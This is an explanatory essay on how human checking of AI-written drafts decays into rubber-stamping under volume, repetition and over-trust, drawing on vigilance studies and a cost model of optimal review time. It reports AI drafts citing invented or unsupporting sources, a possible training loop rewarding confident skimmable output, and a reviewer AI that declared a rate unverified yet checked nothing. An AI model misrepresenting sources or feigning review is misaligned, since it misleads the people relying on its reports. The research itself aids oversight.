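# How human review of AI output thins into rubber-stamping under volume and deadline pressure

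## How AI drafts are checked at work

Human review of AI output means having a person examine what an AI system has written before anyone relies on it. It has become an ordinary part of office work now that large language models can turn a written request into a passable report in minutes. Lawyers, consultants and editors who once wrote first drafts now often correct AI drafts and put their names to them. In corporate takeovers, for example, *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts a target company's documents, extracts the terms that matter to the deal with their page references, and prepares text for the final report. Lawyers correct what it extracts and remain responsible for the risk ratings and the final wording. Much smaller firms do something similar with ordinary chatbots. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study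 of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes people using AI to draft client documents under delivery pressure.

Having a person check AI drafts is usually called "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the phrase for any set-up in which people take an active part in a system's operation, for example by validating its output or making decisions. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, prefer a narrower definition that suits document work better: a person is in the loop when the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution. A required signature meets this definition however routine it has become, so the phrase describes a person's place in the workflow, not how carefully they check the draft. Writers and commentators often use it as though it meant careful checking, a habit that Wilson,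 Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, liken to greenwashing.

### One memo, from prompt to client

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a furniture retailer asks an advisory firm whether to open shops in a neighbouring country. An analyst at the firm enters the question and some notes on the client into an AI research tool. A few minutes later, the tool returns a four-page memo with ten facts about rents, wages, import duties and competitors, each linked to a source, followed by a recommendation to open two shops next spring. The analyst tidies the layout and sends the memo to a manager for review. The manager approves it, a partner signs it, and the retailer takes out a lease based on it.

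A full check by the manager would start by confirming that each of the ten sources exists, concerns the right subject and contains the cited fact. AI drafts fail these three tests at very different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3–13% of cited web addresses were invented. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited answers to research questions, then checked each claim against the linked page. For models from the three large commercial providers, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. At those rates, about two to six of the memo's ten facts would lack support. An AI judge, calibrated against a modest number of manual reviews, scored the claims and failed those that were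 merely uncertain, so an unsupported claim here is not necessarily false.

Newer models do better on at least part of this. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Claude Opus 5 attached a quotation that matched the source word for word to about 98% of its clinical claims. The older GPT-4.1 mini did so for 34–63%, depending on how generously quotations were paired with claims. A matching quotation saves the manager from searching the page, but the manager still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

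Legal citations show why a reviewer needs to check what a source says as well as whether it exists. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, separates fabrication, where the cited case does not exist, from misrepresentation, where the case exists but does not support the point. A database lookup catches most fabrications, but it would have missed the court filing that correctly referenced a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, and attributed to it a sentence that appears nowhere in the opinion. Using another AI model for the check helps only partly. When Verma altered real citations, models caught 93–100% of those switched to an unrelated case. In court opinions, they caught only 37–61% of those that named the right case but the wrong page. They tended to accept a wrong page because it was on the same topic.

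After checking the sources, the manager has to check the reasoning. The recommendation to open two shops may rest on an assumption that none of the ten facts covers, for example that customers abroad will pay the same prices. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) notes that a short AI answer can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long one on a familiar subject may be easy to assess, so the manager cannot estimate the review time from the memo's length. Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no link to open. If the memo leaves out a coming rise in import duty, the advice can be bad even though all ten facts are correct, and only someone who knows the market or does separate research will notice.

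*Review depth* is the amount of work a reviewer does to find errors, which is separate from whether the reviewer approves the draft. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Two analysts receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Both hand over an approved brief, but the second analyst's contains two *escaped errors*, which are errors that pass review and reach the person who uses the work.

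AI errors are easy to find in published work. Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, reports that GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, checked the 45 citations in a report on AI agents by the consulting firm KPMG and found that only five pointed accurately to real sources. The report also gave the share of chief executives who rank AI as a top investment priority as 55%, when the figure in KPMG's own research was 71%. According to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, the report's evidence for the use of AI agents included a railway company's press release from 2019, years before the term "agentic AI" entered public discussion. KPMG withdrew the report and said that it expects staff to apply "human oversight to validate content". Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, reports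 that by the end of July all four of the largest accounting and consulting firms had had such a case. An outsider can't tell from these cases whether a reviewer missed the errors or never looked.

### Three ways the check can thin

Suppose the manager has six memos to clear by five o'clock instead of one. The manager might open the links for only three of the ten facts and trust the rest. This *spot check* can be sensible if the manager picks the three facts on which the recommendation depends. The manager might instead open all ten links but spend only twenty seconds on each, which is long enough to see that the page is about shop rents but too short to find the figure. Most citations of the kind Onweller and colleagues measured would pass that check. Or the manager might approve the memo without checking it.

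All of these occur in practice, sometimes together. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a software company with a "2x" mandate, where the share of code changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68% and the remaining human review also thinned. One reviewer can also work at several depths in one afternoon. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager whose software marks job applicants green, amber or red. The manager reads the green applications and some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button, because nobody with the power to change the outcome gave it real consideration.

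The ICO calls this *rubber-stamping*, which means approving output without doing the checking that others assume the approval certifies. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". Whether an approval is a rubber stamp depends partly on what others believe was checked. If the partner and the retailer both know that the manager checks three facts in ten, the manager is doing what they expect, but if they believe that someone opened every source, the same work is closer to a rubber stamp.

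It is hard for an outside observer to distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for faults in AI systems and an assistant drafted their reports. Participants submitted 150 of 160 drafts unchanged, and one admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". But a careful reader who finds nothing wrong also leaves a draft unchanged, so counts of approvals and edits should be interpreted more carefully than they usually are.

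### Why reviewing differs from writing

An analyst who writes a memo by hand reads each source before using it, so they know which figure came from a government table and which from a blog, and they remember the awkward number they left out. The analyst's footnotes record some of this history, but an AI system's footnotes may not. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. The manager therefore reviews a memo whose sources they did not choose, and the analyst who typed the prompt may be unable to explain the choice either.

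AI drafts also reach the manager as finished prose, whereas human drafts tend to show their weak points in a clumsy paragraph or a margin note to look something up. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) observes that academic peer reviewers long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought. That was a reasonable shortcut while good writing took effort. Now that anyone can produce competent prose on demand, it no longer separates good work from bad, and a reviewer who relies on it will read past a wrong rent figure as easily as a right one.

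*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which concerns policing, argues that a proper review repeats nearly all of the original work. To spot an error in an analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently, in which case the AI system has saved no work. This seems too strong for the ten facts, since finding a reliable rent figure might take an hour and confirming it on a linked page a couple of minutes. It is much closer to the truth for checking the reasoning and finding omissions. The problem is worse when reviewers are outside their own field, as participants in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* warned about AI drafts.

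AI also shifts work from the writer to the reviewer. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang (2026) draw on a panel discussion with industry managers in New Zealand. They estimate that the person producing a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has roughly reversed the split. A "creator" can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15–30 minutes, and the reviewer then spends hours on it. These figures are the panel's impressions rather than measured times, but they fit the memo example, where drafting became much faster but reading the ten sources did not.

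Two psychological effects make the manager's position worse. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act names this bias and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of it. *Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to something they meet repeatedly, so that the fortieth memo gets less attention than the first. Both differ from learning through experience that a tool is reliable. *Calibrated trust*, which matches how often the AI is right, can justify a lighter check, but it does not transfer freely between jobs. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' duties, holds that a lawyer needs evidence about a particular tool on a particular task. After a year of sound memos on shop rents, the manager would still know little about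 how reliable the tool is on tax.

### What the dispute is about

Researchers disagree about what a fall in scrutiny means. Mitchell and colleagues attribute it to prolonged use of AI, which wears down the attention and skill that checking requires. Lijo's analysis allows that it may be a sound adjustment, since once a model errs rarely enough, checking costs more than the errors it would catch. Tate and Yang blame staffing and incentives, because organisations raise output without paying for the extra hours of review, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) likewise predicts that review will become nominal wherever volume persistently exceeds capacity. The same record can fit all of these explanations. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code and found that they approved more and commented less as they gained experience. The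 researchers considered calibration, workload and habit as explanations and leaned towards habit combined with workload, but they had no direct measure of whether the code had improved. Without knowing the cause, a firm could waste money on more reviewers when lighter checking was justified, or praise reviewers for efficiency when they have stopped reading.

### Why software and medicine come into it

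This question is hard to settle in law and consulting because a reviewed memo leaves little evidence. There may be a signature and some tracked changes in a confidential file, and often nobody establishes which facts were wrong. Software teams keep far better records. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, a programmer who wants to change a shared project opens a *pull request*. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines this as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch, or working copy, into another. Colleagues comment on it line by line before anyone merges it, and GitHub keeps the history. Researchers can therefore see who reviewed what, when, and with how many comments, across thousands of changes.

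In medicine, reviewers' judgments can be checked against right answers. An experimenter can show doctors a case with a known diagnosis alongside a wrong AI suggestion, and count how many accept it. For AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note, a checker can compare the note with what the doctor and patient said. The number of errors found still depends on what the checker treats as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes from three AI scribe products, and the share of notes flagged went from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed.

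Neither field is exactly like the advisory firm. Doctors in an experiment know that no patient will suffer from a wrong answer. Software teams can run automated tests on a pull request before they merge it, and these catch some of what a reviewer misses. No comparable tests exist for a client memo, so a lighter review that does little harm in code could do much more harm in a memo.

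## The view that review decays under volume and repetition

Those who hold that review decays argue that people are bad at checking a long run of mostly sound work, however hard they try, and that AI drafting produces more and more of this work. Much of their evidence predates AI, and the oldest comes from wartime radar.

### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more and more signals as their flights went on, although they were well trained and had strong reasons to try. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth then ran. Participants watched a pointer move one step per second around a blank dial and reported when it skipped a step, which happened only 12 times every 20 minutes. Some watched for an hour, some for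 two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

Detection dropped after the first half hour and stayed low. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, puts the initial drop at about 10%, with a slower decline after that. A break restored performance completely, and a telephone message urging people to try harder raised it sharply. People also detect fewer signals when events come faster, even if the same share of events are signals.

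Two findings in the same review weaken the case. In many experiments, people stayed just as alert but became less willing to report a signal as they learned how rare signals were, which may be a reasonable adjustment. And when a group led by Adams gave people complicated displays with up to 36 sources to watch, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though it was far from perfect throughout. Other experimenters, however, found that complexity made the decline worse. Reading a memo is a complicated task, so a manager's attention may not fail after thirty minutes as that of Mackworth's participants did.

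A memo also stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use signals that vanish, whereas a medical image remains in view until the expert moves on. Experiments on searching still images for rare targets are therefore a closer match for document review. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. In simulated baggage screening, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

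Experts also miss more targets when those targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical reading, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. The effect is even stronger for very rare targets. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have often found the effect hard to reduce.

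If document reviewers behave the same way, their *catch rate*, the share of defective drafts whose defect they find, will fall as AI tools improve. A better tool may still let fewer errors through, because its drafts contain fewer. In the baggage experiment, targets became fifty times rarer but only four times as likely to be missed, so the number of missed targets per bag fell to roughly a twelfth. The total number of misses would rise only if the number of bags grew more than twelvefold.

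Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributed many misses to haste. People who seldom find anything speed up, and they can often correct the mistake if they get a second chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, emphasize inattention instead. Sixty people looked for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 displays, with a T in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the experimenters asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of the difference in misses between rare and common targets. The experimenters relied on self-reports and did not control when people's minds wandered, so the causal claim is less secure than the title suggests. A prompt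 to look again may be enough for a hasty reviewer, but a bored reviewer needs different work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Those experiments concern attention, and Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) added an argument about skill. She studied industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers often regarded human operators as unreliable and automated as much of the job as they could. Operators still had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed, but automation undermined their ability to do either.

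Manual skill fades without use, so an expert operator who has spent years monitoring becomes a novice again. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and running the plant takes more skill than usual. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people build and keep it by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first generation of monitors were relying on skills they had learned by running plants manually, which later generations would not have.

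Operators also fail to monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers can require them to keep a log, but Bainbridge remarked that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Much of this applies to the advisory firm. A manager who spent ten years writing memos knows roughly what shop rents should be and may notice a wrong figure without opening the source, while an analyst who has only corrected AI drafts may miss it. A compulsory checklist has the same weakness as the operator's log, since someone can tick "sources opened" ten times without taking in any of the sources.

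Bainbridge's bleakest argument applies less well to office review. If engineers install a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person has no sound basis for judging its decisions, and Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task". A plant operator cannot retrace the computer's decisions as they happen, but the manager can spend an afternoon checking the ten sources if the deadline allows. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they had time but were less effective under time pressure, so tight deadlines make the manager's position more like the operator's.

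### Approval fatigue and lost skill

Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. Users have to pursue their own goals while granting permissions, judging whether each step is safe and keeping track of the plan. As the agent keeps asking for approval, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as "approval fatigue".

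Reviewers who check many similar outputs fall back on shortcuts. Studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that people treated fluent prose or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that an agent would do what its plan said. These shortcuts save time and are often right, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers who rarely do the underlying work lose the knowledge they need to notice when a shortcut has failed.

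Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have, though they do not show it operating. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on what users approve. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, giving later reviewers even less reason to slow down.

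One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. Their reply is stronger for agents than for documents such as memos, which are much more like search results because nothing happens until someone signs them.

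The paper argues a position and presents no new data. Its evidence about current AI comes largely from users' own accounts and early studies, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Skill loss has long been documented in other automated work, but how quickly it affects document reviewers is uncertain.

### When volume exceeds capacity

Even an alert, skilled reviewer can run out of time. *Flow-by-Flow* uses an inequality to show that review can be substantive only while the number of outputs, multiplied by the minutes each one needs, stays within the reviewers' available minutes. Beyond that limit, reviewers must skip some outputs or give each one less time, and either way they find a smaller share of the errors. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists "oversight that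 saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how fast errors can build up. Suppose a reviewer who spends V minutes on a defective draft finds the defect with probability 1 − exp(−V/k), where a larger k means defects take longer to find. Assume k is 5, one draft in ten is defective, and the reviewer divides 60 minutes equally among the drafts.

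| Drafts in the hour | Minutes per draft | Catch rate | Expected errors caught | Expected escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 86% | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 5 | 63% | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 39% | 0.94 | 1.46 |

When volume quadruples, escaped errors increase about eighteenfold. The reviewer also catches more errors, which could make the busier hour look better. *Flow-by-Flow* warns that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which don't include those that escape.

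The formula probably overstates a hurried reviewer's catch rate, because it assumes the first minute on a draft is the most productive. If the reviewer spends the first two minutes working out what the memo is about, the catch rates become 80%, 45% and just under 10%. However, a reviewer who knows which memos are risky can do better by spending more time on those than by splitting the time equally.

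The best evidence that *Flow-by-Flow* cites for the link between time and quality comes from patent offices. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours per application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. People wrote these applications, so the evidence supports the general claim about time but doesn't test whether it holds for AI output.

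The paper then argues that the overload will last. AI lets submissions grow by a percentage each year, while hiring adds roughly the same number of reviewers each year, so the work eventually exceeds what the staff can review. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays that point by only 2.6 years. More accurate AI does not necessarily help. If submissions triple while the error rate halves, harmful approvals still rise by half. Accuracy also reduces only part of the work per item. The reviewer still has to decide whether each passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion before knowing how to test it, and someone still has to act on whatever passes.

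*Flow-by-Flow* calls its inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and restricts the argument to settings where mistakes are costly, no mechanical check can establish correctness, a person or organisation is answerable for errors, and anyone may submit. Patent offices and courts fit these conditions. The advisory firm fits less well because it decides how many memos to sell. If it keeps promising more than its managers can read, the overload is a business decision it could reverse. The argument would also weaken if machines could verify a growing share of the output, as is already happening with some citations.

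### Telling overload from habituation

Overload and habituation both make review less thorough, but they lead to different predictions. Overload leaves the manager too little time for each memo, so the catch rate should recover almost at once when the queue falls from 24 memos an hour to six. Habituation changes the manager, so the catch rate should decline even if the queue never exceeds six, and a quiet week would not necessarily reverse the decline.

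Overload would be a doubtful explanation if reviewers with ample time still missed defects they used to catch, or if a team's catch rate held steady when only its volume doubled. Habituation would be doubtful if the catch rate stayed level through many months of similar work at constant volume, or if newcomers checked as thinly as veterans under the same load. Counts of approvals and comments, such as those in code review logs, are not enough to test either explanation. A more direct test is to plant known errors, called *seeded errors*, in drafts at a constant rate and see whether reviewers find them.

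Tiredness and lost skill can both be mistaken for habituation. A tired reviewer does worse on the last memo of the day than on the first and recovers after a rest, as Mackworth's participants did. Rest doesn't restore lost skill, and the loss should show when the reviewer has to write a memo without AI.

Volume and repetition may also work together. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 48 men watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours with 4, 8 or 16 targets on the screen. The men with 4 or 8 targets showed no decline. Those with 16 were slower overall and took longer to notice signals as the session went on, although the number of targets stayed the same. If reviewing documents is similar, a manager might review six memos an hour all afternoon without becoming less careful, but at 24 an hour might review poorly from the start and get worse over time.

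## The view that better AI warrants less checking

A firm that checks every AI draft spends much of its time confirming that good work is correct. Supporters of less checking argue that reviewers should weigh this time against the harm done by errors that get through. On this view, the right amount of checking falls as AI errs less often, eventually to zero. A manager who spent twelve minutes on each memo last year and spends four now may therefore have adjusted sensibly to a better tool.

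Some people give this reason for checking less. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes. Among those who did not, some said their tasks were unimportant, and one said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Others had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the tool, but some trusted it for poor reasons, such as its supposed access to the entire internet.

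In experiments for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants relied less on wrong AI answers when they could earn a larger bonus for doing the task properly. This suggests that they were partly choosing how carefully to check.

### How much checking pays

Lijo turns this argument into a model that gives the best checking time. An AI draft contains an error with probability q. If it does, the reviewer needs k minutes on average to find it, using the same detection formula as in the earlier calculation of drafts per hour. Repairing an error takes R minutes if the reviewer finds it, but an error the reviewer misses takes up c minutes of someone's time later, where c is larger than R.

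Suppose the reviewer spends V minutes on a draft and has a catch rate of s = 1 − exp(−V/k). The expected cost of the draft has three parts: V minutes of checking, q × s × R minutes of repairs, and q × (1 − s) × c minutes of dealing with escaped errors. Added together, these come to

V + qc − q(c − R)s.

The reviewer should continue as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute elsewhere. After V minutes, the next one saves about q(c − R)exp(−V/k)/k minutes. The saving is largest at the start and shrinks as the check goes on, because the reviewer has probably already found any error there was. Setting it equal to one minute gives the best checking time:

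V = k ln(q/q0), where q0 = k/(c − R).

The quantity q0 is the *break-even error rate*. If the AI makes errors less often than this, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time, and the reviewer should not check at all.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to fix, or 600 minutes to fix if review misses it. The break-even rate is then 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%.

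| AI error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Catch rate | Drafts with an escaped error | Total expected cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% | 25.8 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% | 9.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, a sensible reviewer cuts checking time by about two-thirds and misses a much larger share of the remaining errors. The decay view predicts the same changes, so a falling catch rate alone does not show that reviewers have become careless.

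The table also shows the limits of this defence. A reviewer can properly check about fourteen drafts an hour at a 2% error rate, but fewer than five at 10%. The reviewer in the earlier calculation, who cleared 24 drafts an hour with a tenth of them defective, spent 2.5 minutes on each when 12.3 were justified.

The break-even rate depends heavily on how long an escaped error takes to fix. If it took one hour instead of ten, the rate would be 10%. If it took a hundred hours, the rate would be about 0.08%, and a mistaken shop lease could easily take longer than that to fix. The rate also applies to whole drafts, whereas accuracy figures often describe single facts. If an AI tool gets each fact right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, about 10% of memos with ten facts will contain at least one error. In the best result that Onweller and colleagues measured, the cited pages supported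 77% of claims. At that rate, more than nine in ten such memos would contain an unsupported claim, which is far too many to justify skipping the check.

### Why better AI need not mean fewer escaped errors

Above the break-even rate, the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85% however good the AI is. That share is q × exp(−V/k). At the best checking time, exp(−V/k) equals q0/q, so q cancels out, leaving q0.

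The reviewer keeps checking until the share of drafts with an undetected error is too small to justify another minute. That break-even rate depends on how long errors take to find and how much harm they do, not on how many there were at the start. Better AI therefore shortens checking but leaves the same share of drafts with errors after review, until the AI's own error rate falls below the break-even rate. Above that rate, each tenfold drop in the AI's error rate saves 11.5 minutes of checking.

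A firm that wants its reviewers to miss fewer errors would do better to make errors easier to find, for example by linking each figure to the exact line of its source. If this halved the average time to find an error, the share of drafts with a missed error would also halve, to 0.42%.

The escape rate is exactly constant only if detection follows Lijo's formula and the reviewer always reads to the end of the allotted time. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the rate changed as the AI improved. If the reviewer stops on finding the error, slightly more drafts go out with an error when the AI is better. The share is 0.60% when the AI errs 30% of the time and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time.

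### What over-trust costs

Reviewers can choose the right checking time only if they know the AI's error rate. Suppose the AI errs in 10% of drafts but the reviewer believes it errs in 1%. The reviewer checks each draft for less than a minute, saving about 12 minutes per draft in checking and repairs. But errors now escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%, and at ten hours each, the additional errors use up nearly 46 minutes per draft. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft, yet a manager who looks only at the reviewer's hours sees a large gain in productivity.

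The opposite mistake is much less harmful. A reviewer who believes the AI is ten times worse than it is wastes about 7 minutes per draft. The loss from over-trust is also smaller when the AI is nearly good enough to leave unchecked. At a true error rate of 2%, skipping the check loses only 2.5 minutes. The exact figures depend on the detection formula, but Lijo proves that for any detection curve, over-trust never makes review slower and never reduces escaped errors.

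### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions about AI reviewers: that they check more when they expect more errors, and that over-trust makes them faster and worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs, each containing nine financial figures for three companies, taken from filings too recent to be in the AI models' training data. Lijo left some drafts unchanged and planted one wrong figure in others, such as a figure from an earlier period. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed each draft. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check saved time on average whenever the error rate exceeded 4.5%.

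When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but without the gradual increase the model predicts. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them. At a 2% error rate, it looked up none in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it looked up all nine in just over half, and at 10% and above it did so in every review.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when 30% did. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, though it always checked something when given the true rate. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Using the times the instructions assigned to checks and errors, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it opened a line that exposed one, so the entire loss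 came from lines it never opened. An instruction to treat the 3% rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

This is weak evidence about people. Lijo tested one AI model, which had the costs in its instructions and did the arithmetic, while a manager on deadline rarely knows what an escaped error will cost. Each review took place in a separate session, so fatigue or boredom could not build up over a long run of sound drafts. Nine lookups exposed every planted error, so the experiment could not test whether the escape rate stays constant when searches can miss errors.

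The human evidence is harder to interpret. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI recommendations of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its advice blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more critical and improved their own skills. A sensible reviewer would also spend less time when the AI is better, so the recruiters weren't necessarily wrong to do so. Following the advice blindly looks more like over-trust.

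To distinguish complacency from a justified reduction in checking, researchers need to compare what people do with what they ought to do. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes this comparison for a flight simulation with one automated task. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, contrary to what one would expect from complacency.

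### Planned sampling and unplanned drift

Manufacturers have long had rules for reducing checks deliberately rather than letting them slip. Brown and Rutemiller's *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics* describes one set of rules, the US military standard MIL-STD-105D. Inspectors test a random sample from each lot of goods and record the results. If they reject two out of five consecutive lots, they must apply a stricter pass mark until five lots in a row pass. They may take smaller samples only after ten lots in a row have passed with few defects, and only while production is steady. They must return to normal inspection after a single lot with too many defects.

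The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived a blunter rule, close to Lijo's break-even rate, under which a factory inspects everything or nothing, depending on the costs and the defect rate. Papadakis, who applied it to several manufacturing cases, stresses that the rule is valid only if the factory monitors its process continuously and keeps out any batches made while the process was out of control. In several cases, the process never became good enough for the factory to stop inspecting everything. AI drafting can easily fail Papadakis's condition too, since a supplier may update the model or a client may ask about an unfamiliar country.

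A manager who drifts into spot checks has none of these safeguards. They tend to open the links that look odd or load quickly, keep no count of errors, and have no rule for when to return to full checking. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, about 11% of the people who answered the question said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which leaves plausible errors unchecked.

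Drift can also reinforce itself if the reviewer learns the error rate only from the errors they find. Using Lijo's example numbers, suppose the AI errs in 2% of drafts and the reviewer starts with the right belief. They check for 4.3 minutes, find errors in about 1.2% of drafts and conclude that the AI has improved. They cut checking to about 1.5 minutes and now find errors in only 0.5% of drafts. This is below the break-even rate, so they stop checking, although the AI still errs in 2% of drafts. Fatigue plays no part, and each step looks reasonable to the reviewer. The same thing happens at any true error rate between 0.85% and about 3.4%. Above that, the reviewer finds enough errors to keep checking.

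Thorough random audits prevent this, but small samples often miss rare errors. If 2% of drafts are defective, a manager who checks 20 of them perfectly has only a 33% chance of finding a defect (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the manager's checks catch only 60% of defects, the chance is 21%. The manager will therefore most likely find no defects in a sample of 20, even when the AI's error rate is more than twice the break-even rate.

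Proving that checking is unnecessary takes much more work. Lijo calculates that a firm needs 352 error-free audits, all on the same kind of task, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. At six memos a day, that takes about twelve weeks. Even a tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, which is low enough to pass, has only about a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. Fewer audits are needed when errors matter less. In Lijo's experiment, where the break-even rate was 4.5%, 67 error-free audits would have been enough, and Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

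Firms can also use the AI's stated confidence to decide what to check. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of financial document work. When the models gave no confidence ratings, a reviewer had to check everything, with no basis for choosing what to skip. When they cited sources and rated their confidence, the reviewer could check the least confident 49% and keep the remaining error rate within 1% in 17 of 20 set-ups. But on summaries of real filings, the confidence ratings separated right from wrong hardly better than chance. Accuracy also ranged from 100% on extracting fixed fields to 80% on reconciling accounts, so firms should not trust a model on the second task because it did well on the first.

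### Assumptions that real reviews break

Lijo's model assumes at most one error per draft, but the retailer's memo may have several, and they may share a cause, such as a table that the AI misread. A reviewer who finds one error then has reason to check the rest more closely. The model doesn't account for this because it fixes the checking time in advance.

Another assumption in the model is that every repair works. Suppose instead that one repair in five leaves the draft wrong and nobody notices. Even if the reviewer allows for this when deciding how long to check, about 2.9% of drafts go out with an error when the AI errs 10% of the time, and 1.3% when it errs 2% of the time. Better AI then does produce cleaner work, because there are fewer repairs to get wrong.

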